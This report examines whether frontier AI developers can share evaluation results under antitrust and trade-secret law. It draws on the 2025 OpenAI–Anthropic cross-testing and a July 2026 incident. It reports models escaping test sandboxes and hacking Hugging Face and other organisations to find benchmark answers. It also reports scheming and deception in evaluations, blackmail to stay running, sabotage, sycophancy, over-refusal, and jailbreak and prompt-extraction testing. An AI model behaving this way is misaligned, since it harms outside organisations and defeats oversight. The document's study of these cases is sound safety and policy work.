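# Sharing AI Evaluation Results Between Companies: Antitrust and Intellectual Property

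## What do AI evaluations find, and what would sharing them involve?

Frontier developers are companies that build some of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Before releasing a model, and often during training, they run structured tests, called evaluations, of what it can do or how it behaves. Evaluations include fixed sets of questions, trials with human volunteers, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail. Some findings matter only to the developer's own product, but many would also help competitors, who train similar systems by similar methods and may soon run into the same problems.

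Competitors exchange little evaluation information directly, and antitrust and intellectual property law both affect any attempt to exchange more. Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, restricts agreements and conduct that reduce competition. Evaluation results can reveal competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as release plans, that would help a rival predict or match a company's next move. Rivals who discuss an alarming result may also end up agreeing to hold back a product.

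A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that shares its private test questions, or the prompts that got the best performance from a model, may give away something it paid for. If it shares them carelessly, it may also weaken its claim that they were trade secrets.

### The main kinds of evaluation

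A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body founded in 2023 by leading developers, calls such an ability a "capability of concern". Behaviour evaluations test whether a model deceives its users, cheats on its task or evades oversight. Tests of resistance to misuse measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them.

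Whether a model's safeguards are on or off greatly affects its test results. Testers who want to know the limit of a model's ability usually switch them off. OpenAI (2026) describes running its cybersecurity tests without the filters that block high-risk requests in its products, to estimate the most its models could do. Testers leave the safeguards on when they are measuring how well a model resists misuse. A company that published only results with safeguards on would make its model look less dangerous than it might be if somebody bypassed them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists this practice among the known faults of published reports.

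Evaluations also differ in method, and the Frontier Model Forum classifies biological evaluations by both method and scientific domain. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. In a red-teaming exercise, specialists probe the model freely. An uplift study measures how much better a group with the model performs than a group with only ordinary tools such as internet search.

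### How an evaluation produces a result

In an invented example that will come up again later, a developer finds that a model it has trained but not made public (a pre-release model) gives real help with a biological-weapons task.

Evaluators make a series of choices to reach that finding. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and the companies, then listed 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should disclose. The list follows the steps of an evaluation fairly closely.

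The developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. *STREAM* gives the example of a small group with no more than undergraduate training in science and about $15,000 to spend. The developer then chooses a test to represent a difficult step along that path. Suppose it writes 50 questions about finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. It picks the exact version of the model to test and decides how much help to give it, which evaluators call elicitation. This includes how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow, and whether to supply search or other software. Human experts or another model then mark the answers. Suppose the model scores 70%, while trained biologists average 50%.

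The score still needs interpreting, ideally against thresholds the developer set in advance. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has it, because answering questions about laboratory work is probably much easier than guiding someone through it. The model in the example scores 70%, so the developer brings in specialists to red-team it, and they conclude that it does provide real help.

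Any of these choices can change the score. If testers prompt a capable model badly, it looks harmless. If they alter a public test, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI changed a public benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. That seems sensible, but readers need to know about the change.

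### Five things a company could pass to a rival

In the hypothetical case, the developer could "share the evaluation" by passing on any of the following, listed from least to most detailed.

1. **A bare warning.** The developer tells its rival that a new model gives real help with a certain class of biological task, and suggests that the rival check its own. It supplies no figures and no method.
2. **A score.** The rival hears that the model reached 70% against 50% for trained biologists. It can now judge how large the problem is, provided that it knows roughly what the test involved.
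3. **The method and the test questions.** The rival can run the same test on its own models and get a figure that means the same thing. Questions that circulate widely can lose their value, however, because a model may meet the answers in training or find them online.
4. **Transcripts and prompts.** These record what the testers typed and what the model produced. They show how the model helped, and which approach brought the help out. They are also the closest thing to instructions for anyone who wants to repeat the result with bad intent.
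5. **Access to the model.** The rival runs whatever tests it likes, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into material to publish, material for trusted networks and material to keep private. Detailed methods and most full threat models go to the trusted networks, which expressly include other AI developers. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay with the developer and others who need them for a decision, such as evaluators or national security agencies. The brief would still allow a company to release a vulnerability after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months, and to lend private test sets to others through a body like the Forum.

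The brief records preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies and is not binding. Still, it indicates that those companies consider it reasonable to show a competitor much of the third step and some of the analysis that would accompany the fourth.

### What companies publish and what stays private

Most public information about evaluations comes from system cards, also called model cards or model reports, which developers issue when they release a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the company's conclusions about catastrophic risk, compares the models with earlier ones on named cybersecurity tests, and reports findings from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Such a card gives rivals the first two steps of the ladder and parts of the third.

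Model reports often give too little information to work with. McCaslin and colleagues found that they frequently leave out basic details of method and often rely on privately built tests with little documentation. Governments may see more, since several developers already give many details of their evaluations to outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

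Developers have good reason to withhold some details. A precise account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, and even drawing attention to a promising route can do harm. The Forum's brief accepts that once a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level. Public reports therefore give less detail about more dangerous findings. In the invented case, competitors relying on the system card would learn less about the result they most needed to understand than about any other.

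A card published with a release also comes too late to warn anyone about what the developer saw in testing months before, and a model that is never released may not get a card at all. This gap now appears to be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article in the news outlet Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If the companies do keep these models internal, reporting tied to releases will cover less and less of the important evaluation results.

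### Why share at all?

The simplest argument for sharing results is that different developers' models have flaws in common. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that technical staff at one company may find a risk that also affects other companies' models and needs fixing before a hostile actor exploits it. In the biological case, a rival with a model of similar ability has probably built a similar hazard, but may not yet have run the test that would reveal it.

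Every testing team has its own habits and favours certain threats, which leads to blind spots. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives this as a reason for companies to test one another's models, and argues that disclosing incidents and near-misses would keep them from repeating each other's mistakes. Some dangers may not show up in tests of a single product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that are not apparent when testers examine either one alone. If one company makes the agent and another makes the software, neither is well placed to notice these capabilities.

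Shared tests also let readers compare models, which they can't do from system cards when each company uses its own test. ExploitGym, a benchmark that academic researchers published in May 2026, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped to run it on their models. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and its older GPT-5.4 on 54. No other combination of model and agent software reached 15.

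Finally, McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluation results can help outsiders prepare for capabilities that have not yet arrived. In the invented case, a competitor some months behind the developer could use that time to build safeguards before its own model reached the same level.

These are mostly arguments from plausibility. Direct evidence that one company's disclosure helps another is scarcer, but the summer of 2026 supplied some.

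### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June. OpenAI's models had exploited a software flaw, which the company reported to the software's maker on 6 July. It resumed cybersecurity testing the next day. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, informed law enforcement, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that an AI agent was responsible but could not tell which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17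 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

On 20 July the two companies compared information about stolen credentials, and OpenAI realised that its own models had probably carried out the intrusion. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. In updates the following week, it said it was notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research would independently assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI did not mention a private warning to any competing developer in the announcement or the updates.

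The public warning prompted a competitor, Anthropic, to begin searching its own records for similar escapes on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed it for about three months, but staff identified all three by the day after the search began. Anthropic told its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, published its account on 30 July and urged other developers to run similar reviews.

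Anthropic received little more than a bare warning, the first step of the ladder. It did not need more, because its own failures had a different cause, which OpenAI's transcripts would not have revealed. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, whereas a misconfigured test environment had left Claude with an open connection. The useful information was that such a failure could happen, which is fairly strong evidence that even a bare warning can be very valuable.

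The case has limits as a model for routine sharing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the lesson that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew from it: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue runs a business built on openness. The circumstances were also unusual, because the victim had already gone public and was investigating, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay quiet. A developer that discovers a biological-weapons capability in its own laboratory does not face an investigation by an outside victim.

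A standing arrangement with competitors would not necessarily have produced an earlier warning either, because OpenAI could not have shared a finding it did not yet understand. The company acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' communications with one another meant.

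## What have competing AI companies shared with each other so far?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results at the same time. This is probably the fullest direct exchange between frontier developers on the public record. Companies have also tested rivals' products without any exchange, researchers at competing firms have written papers together, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety.

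### How the 2025 exercise worked

In June and July 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to the public. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, and OpenAI usually left the feature on.

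Each company reached the other's models through an API, which software developers use to send requests to a model and receive its answers. As heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out, this meant testing GPT rather than ChatGPT, the product built around it. OpenAI (2025) reports that it used Anthropic's public API and that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. Such safeguards typically include filters on users' requests. The models kept their training to refuse harmful requests, and the testers wanted to see how well that training worked.

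OpenAI wanted to explore what it calls propensities, the kinds of worrying behaviour a model might attempt, and did not try to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in real use. Neither company ran an uplift study. The exercise therefore covered behaviour and resistance to misuse, but not the kind of dangerous-capability evaluation that produced the finding in the invented biological case.

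### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI first tested how well the models followed the right instructions. A company that builds an app on a model writes a hidden system message, which should take priority over anything the app's users type. OpenAI put a password in that message and sent prompts designed to extract it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations, where simulated users pressed the models to break the system message's rules, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models. OpenAI had expected the Claude models to do well, because its red-teamers had developed those prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models.

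The next tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The reasoning models from both companies mostly resisted, though each failed at least a few times, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions phrased in the past tense. Asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past, both Claude models answered with disclaimers, while o3 and o4-mini did not answer.

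The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on this jailbreaking test, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that marking errors explained most of the gap. The automatic grader often marked tactful answers as harmful. In one prompt, a landlord who disliked children, old people and disabled people asked for something polite to tell them. Sonnet 4 passed with a blunt refusal, while Opus 4 failed after listing lawful criteria such as credit history and explaining the landlord's duties under fair housing law. A rival that received the scores without the transcripts would have thought Claude was easier to jailbreak than it was.

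OpenAI also asked factual questions with web browsing switched off. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of them, so they made few false statements but also gave few useful answers. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but it also invented more facts. On a separate set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so much of the difference between them was in how readily they guessed.

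OpenAI tested for scheming using 13 simulated jobs designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In one, a model can get a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each job 100 times and counted how often the model misbehaved. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 misbehaved least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning misbehaved more. Overall, the two companies' models misbehaved at almost the same rate.

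The models' written reasoning differed in a way that the averages didn't show. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly in its reasoning, but Opus 4 often did much the same thing without using any language of deception. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to catch deception by monitoring a model's reasoning.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes three evaluation methods. Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations, many of them long and strange. Researchers built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model might choose to do harm without being told to. An investigator agent ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, with about 100 turns per audit.

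The models differed most clearly in how willing they were to cooperate with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often when the user did little more than ask. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

All the models showed some sycophancy, which Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) defines as excessive agreement with users, even when their ideas are wrong or dangerous. In the worst cases, a model pushed back at first but then began to affirm a simulated user's paranoid delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. All the models would also attempt blackmail to keep themselves running when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. In tests of subtle sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they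 were generally better at complex tasks. Once Anthropic accounted for that, o4-mini looked relatively effective at sabotage.

In Anthropic's tests, o3 did better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures of alignment. Anthropic published that result anyway, which is some evidence that it reported candidly.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's refusal rates seem to conflict because the companies counted different things. Anthropic counted how often a model refused a request it should have accepted. o3 did this in about 4% of extreme scenarios, the highest rate of any model, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. OpenAI counted how often a model declined to give a fact it was unsure of. The Claude models did this on as many as 70% of questions, and o3 on far fewer. A company that received only the figures, the second step of the ladder, could easily have misread them, and would have needed the method, the third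 step, to understand either one.

### How much weight the results can bear

Both companies warned against using the results to rank them. OpenAI said it could not make a strictly fair comparison because it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and had different access to them. It had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, which could make those models look worse. Opus 4 and o3 also sometimes detected that they were being tested, which may have changed their behavior.

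Anthropic's tests had different problems. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, and those models may have their own biases. Most of the tests used a text-based setup that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests depended on prefilling, where the tester writes the start of a model's reply and the model continues it. OpenAI's API did not offer prefilling to outsiders.

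Tests that a company builds around its own models and software often work poorly on a competitor's models. Sharing the test questions, or even the model, doesn't solve this, because someone still has to adapt the test. The company that made the model is usually best placed to do that.

The exercise is stronger evidence that such testing is practical than that it is useful. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, though it thought standard tools would make future rounds easier. It valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing. But it said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, and it named no serious flaw that it had learned of only from Anthropic, though a company has little reason to publicize such a flaw. In comments quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse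 risks*, Anthropic argued that such testing is useful because there are too many ways to design these scenarios for any single team to explore them all.

Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were also less friendly than the exercise suggests. Techzine reports that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models over its terms of use. Both companies said this was unrelated to the exercise.

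### Why did they test only released models?

A company that tests a rival's released model learns relatively little that it couldn't find out as a paying customer. The relaxed safeguards gave each company some extra information, but neither saw what the other was about to launch. The warning would have been much more valuable for an unreleased model, because its developer could have fixed the problem before the public had access.

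Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies limited their work to released models "potentially" because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. He cites no statement from either company, and neither appears to have confirmed his explanation. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the choice.

There are also commercial reasons to hold a new model back. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, weeks after the testing, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that the exercise did not include it. If OpenAI had given Anthropic early access, its competitor would have learned the strengths, weaknesses and probable timing of a major product. An antitrust lawyer would have advised caution about sharing such competitively sensitive information, but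 OpenAI would probably have wanted to protect it even without antitrust law. Convenience may have mattered too, since a public API was already available. The choice of models therefore can't show whether fear of antitrust law held the companies back.

### Has anyone repeated or extended it?

Anthropic and OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI hoped it would serve as an example for the whole industry. It is unclear whether they have held a second round. Google did not take part in the first round, but other companies have since published tests of its models.

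OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports tests conducted with Apollo Research for covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The tests found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes four kinds of failure in models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. The team included staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, among others.

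This testing went in one direction. A company can test a rival's public model without the rival's help, without relaxed safeguards, and without having its own models tested in return. When it publishes the results, the rival learns them along with everyone else. One-way testing is easier to arrange than a mutual exercise and can still uncover problems, but it can't cover models that developers keep private. Safeguards outside the model may also hide weaknesses that a mutual exercise would expose.

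### Research papers by staff of rival companies

Researchers at competing companies also write papers together. In 2025, people from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they answer. According to OpenAI's summary, they concluded that this monitoring was a fragile but effective way to detect possible scheming.

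*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined the written guidelines for how models should behave. The team included Anthropic staff and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a rival AI company. They generated more than 300,000 queries in which two of a guideline's principles conflict, then compared how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI responded. The queries exposed thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the guidelines. The team released its dataset, so any competitor has access to much of the third step, the method and test questions.

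Co-authors must discuss their ideas before they publish, so these papers show that technical staff at rival companies work together, but not that anyone shared private test results. General research like this can be useful to a competitor without revealing anything about a particular unreleased model, which probably makes it easier for a company to approve.

### The September 2026 talks

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals cooperating on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

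Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a widely read essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. The three companies were already discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, so the talks did not begin as a response to it.

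The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he had called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

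Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few large companies deciding what those guardrails should be and who could take part. Smaller competitors could make a similar complaint if those companies shared safety findings only among themselves, since everyone outside the group would have to discover the same hazards alone.

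A body of this kind would put models through outside testing before release, which the 2025 exercise did not do. It would not necessarily help competitors learn from one another, because it could report a model's results privately to the developer and tell the other members nothing. Lehane's reported remarks about the talks concern coordination and plans, and do not indicate that the companies had exchanged any evaluation results.

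### Which steps of the ladder remain empty?

The table places each case on the five-step ladder: a warning alone, a score, the method and test questions, transcripts and prompts, and access to the model. It includes OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Case | What competitors received | Steps reached | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Access with some safeguards relaxed; published scores, methods and sample transcripts | 2 to 5, the fourth only in part | Released |
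| One-way tests of rivals' models | Published findings and methods | 2 and 3 | Mostly released |
| Joint research papers | Ideas, methods and sometimes a dataset | Part of 3 | Released, or none in particular |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | A public warning and some detail | Mainly 1 | Included an unreleased research model |
| Three-company talks, 2026 | Discussion of a standards body | None known | None known |

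Competitors have reached every step at least in part for released models. The only clear example involving unreleased models is OpenAI's disclosure, which was a public announcement, not a planned exchange between competitors.

There is also no public example of one company sharing dangerous-capability findings with another. The misuse tests of 2025 showed that some models were willing to discuss biological weapons, but did not show that their answers would help a competent attacker. The developer in the invented biological case would find no public precedent for privately warning another company about such a result, or for passing on the score, the test or the transcripts. Companies may have done so privately, particularly under the information-sharing agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, where exchanges may leave no public record.

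## When does sharing evaluation results break competition law?

US law does not forbid competitors from sharing safety test results. The legal risk comes mostly from what else the results reveal, such as a launch date, and from what the companies agree to do about them. In the hypothetical biological case, the developer could probably warn a rival privately without breaking the law. If the two companies then agreed to hold back their models until both had fixed the problem, they would take a serious legal risk, and a good motive would give them little protection.

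### How a Sherman Act case works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law on agreements between competitors. It prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the companies had an agreement and that it restrained trade.

An exchange of information usually counts as an agreement. Carstensen (2020), an emeritus law professor, points out that competitors cannot exchange information without some understanding that they will do so. That understanding need not be written down. In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another their latest prices on request, each expecting the same in return. The Court found an agreement even though the exchanges were irregular and any company could stop at any time. The dissenting justices accepted that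 finding.

Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone, such as a developer that decides by itself to publish its results or delay its model. A single unprompted warning to a rival might also fall outside Section 1, but developers who regularly warned each other would have much the same kind of agreement as the box makers had.

Courts mainly use two tests to decide whether an agreement unlawfully restrains trade. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, a court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The choice of test often decides the case, because defendants cannot use an agreement's benefits to justify it under the per se rule.

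### Who can sue, and what can they win?

The Department of Justice can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their states' antitrust laws. Customers, competitors and other private parties can also sue. Felstead cites the FTC's observation that private parties bring most antitrust suits.

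A private plaintiff that wins damages receives three times its proven loss (treble damages), plus its legal fees. In a dispute over a safety code for electrical wiring, described below, the jury awarded one manufacturer $3.8 million, according to the appeal judge, Lumbard. Trebling raises that to $11.4 million. A class action on behalf of everyone who pays for an AI service could lead to far larger damages.

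However, a plaintiff must prove harm as well as an exchange. In *Todd v. Exxon Corp*, an appeals-court ruling on oil companies that shared salary data, Sotomayor (2001) explained that the harm must be to competition across the market as well as to the plaintiff herself. A customer who objected to a private warning about biological weapons would have to explain how it raised her bill or gave her a worse product. She could show harm much more easily if the companies had agreed to delay a launch, because she would have gone without something she wanted to buy.

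Companies may still worry about claims they expect to defeat. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that a developer's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, treble damages, class actions that follow the first case, and state attorneys general who don't have to share the federal government's priorities. A sympathetic federal administration therefore can't remove the risk.

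The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces the antitrust risk of some joint work. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages. Felstead thinks that designing red-teaming protocols together or exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify. But the protection requires a contract, and it doesn't cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products.

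### What the courts have said about exchanging information

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s show the contrast between unlawful and lawful information sharing. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers exchanged details of individual sales and met often to discuss them, aiming to raise prices. The Court found a violation. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925), it allowed flooring makers to collect and publish average costs and past prices because they had not agreed to fix prices or limit production. The averages were of little use for monitoring a particular rival, and customers could read them too.

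The box makers in the 1969 case had a stronger defence than the hardwood producers but still lost. Prices were falling, a new competitor could set up for $50,000 to $75,000, and the number of producers in the south-eastern United States had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. But the 18 defendants supplied about 90% of the market, and a company that learned a rival's price usually matched it. Justice Fortas, who agreed with the result, pointed to evidence that prices had sometimes dropped sharply when companies stopped exchanging price information. The three dissenters thought the government had not proved any harm. Frontier AI developers could not argue that entry is easy, because building a leading model costs far more than opening a box factory.

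After that decision, it was unclear whether such exchanges were illegal per se until the Supreme Court settled the question in the 1970s. As Sotomayor recounts, the Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that exchanging prices and other information does not always harm competition and can make markets more efficient. Judges should look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The Court considered exchanges of current prices the most dangerous.

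*Todd v. Exxon* applied this approach to 14 oil and petrochemical companies, which employed 80–90% of their industry's workforce. According to the complaint, the companies used detailed surveys to compare the pay of managers and technical staff. A consultancy compiled the figures, but a company could get a breakdown covering as few as three competitors. Staff from the companies also met at least three times a year and discussed future salary budgets. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that the scheme lowered Exxon's pay bill by $20 million a year. A trial judge dismissed her claim, but the appeals court revived it without deciding whether her allegations were true.

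Enforcers have continued to treat agreements to exchange sensitive information as possible violations in their own right. The Justice Department took this position in litigation over pork prices, according to The Sling, an outlet on competition policy. The department urged the court to examine the companies' reasons and the state of the market rather than concentrate on market shares.

### How would AI developers fare under *Todd*?

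The structure of the market counts against the developers. A few companies can coordinate more easily than many, and the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Coordination is also easier when products are interchangeable. AI models differ in style, price and ability, which should help the developers, since courts have found that coordination is hard when products vary as much as business jets do. But the oil companies' jobs also differed, and the companies built a common scale to compare them. Sotomayor thought this had in effect made the jobs interchangeable.

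A shared benchmark might do something similar for AI models. This matters little if the benchmark measures knowledge of failed laboratory procedures, which few customers pay for. A cybersecurity benchmark is more of a concern, because a model that is good at exploiting software flaws is probably also good at ordinary programming, which is a large part of what developers sell.

The age of the information matters because companies can coordinate more easily using recent data, and more easily still using each other's future plans. Results for a pre-release model are recent and hint at what the company will sell next. Courts also prefer industry averages to figures for named companies, but a warning about a model is only useful if it identifies the model.

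Finally, courts treat exchanges of information more leniently when the public can see what was shared. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their 2025 exercise, which counts in its favor, but the secrecy of a private exchange about biological weapons would count against it. A developer that keeps its detailed methods within trusted networks, as the Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends, gives up public visibility, one of the features that courts find most reassuring. The danger of giving instructions to terrorists is a convincing reason to withhold a transcript, but a much weaker reason to withhold a score alone.

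### Would an exchange have fitted the old "safety zones"?

Until 2023, companies could consult some numerical thresholds. The Department of Justice and the FTC had told hospitals and other health-care providers in the 1990s that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge exchanges of price, cost and wage data that met certain conditions. Companies in other industries used these "safety zones" as a guide. The conditions were:

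- An independent third party ran the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- Nobody could work out an individual provider's figures from the results.

If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum gave a third party their scores on the biological test, they would have one more contributor than the minimum. If every score counted equally, each would make up about 17% of the average, which is below the limit. But if the third party weighted the scores by revenue or number of users, one or two large companies might exceed the limit.

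But the average would be nearly useless. If one model scored 70% and the other five scored 40%, the members would receive a figure of 45%. That is below the trained biologists' 50%, so they would see little reason to worry. A company that had scored 40% could subtract its own result and work out that the other five averaged 46%, but it still wouldn't know that one of them had found a hazard.

The three-month delay would be just as damaging. In July, a warning about the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its records. Under the old conditions, Anthropic would not have received that warning until October.

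A useful safety warning is recent and concerns a particular model, so it has the features that the zones excluded. The zones dealt with prices, costs and wages, and falling outside them did not make an exchange illegal, but it had to pass the ordinary tests. Companies have had less official guidance since the agencies withdrew the zones. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations between competitors in December 2024, though they opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026) records.

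### Why is safety a weak defence?

US courts leave little room for a developer accused of restraining trade to argue that it was trying to prevent a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

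The Court explained that the rule of reason is a test of whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and that a defendant cannot use it to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. The justices made no exception for engineers, even though engineers often work on large projects that affect public safety. AI developers who defended a joint delay by arguing that the race to release models is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

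Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. That harm is larger in scale than a bridge collapse, but a collapse can also kill people who never hired an engineer, and the Court was not persuaded by the danger to them.

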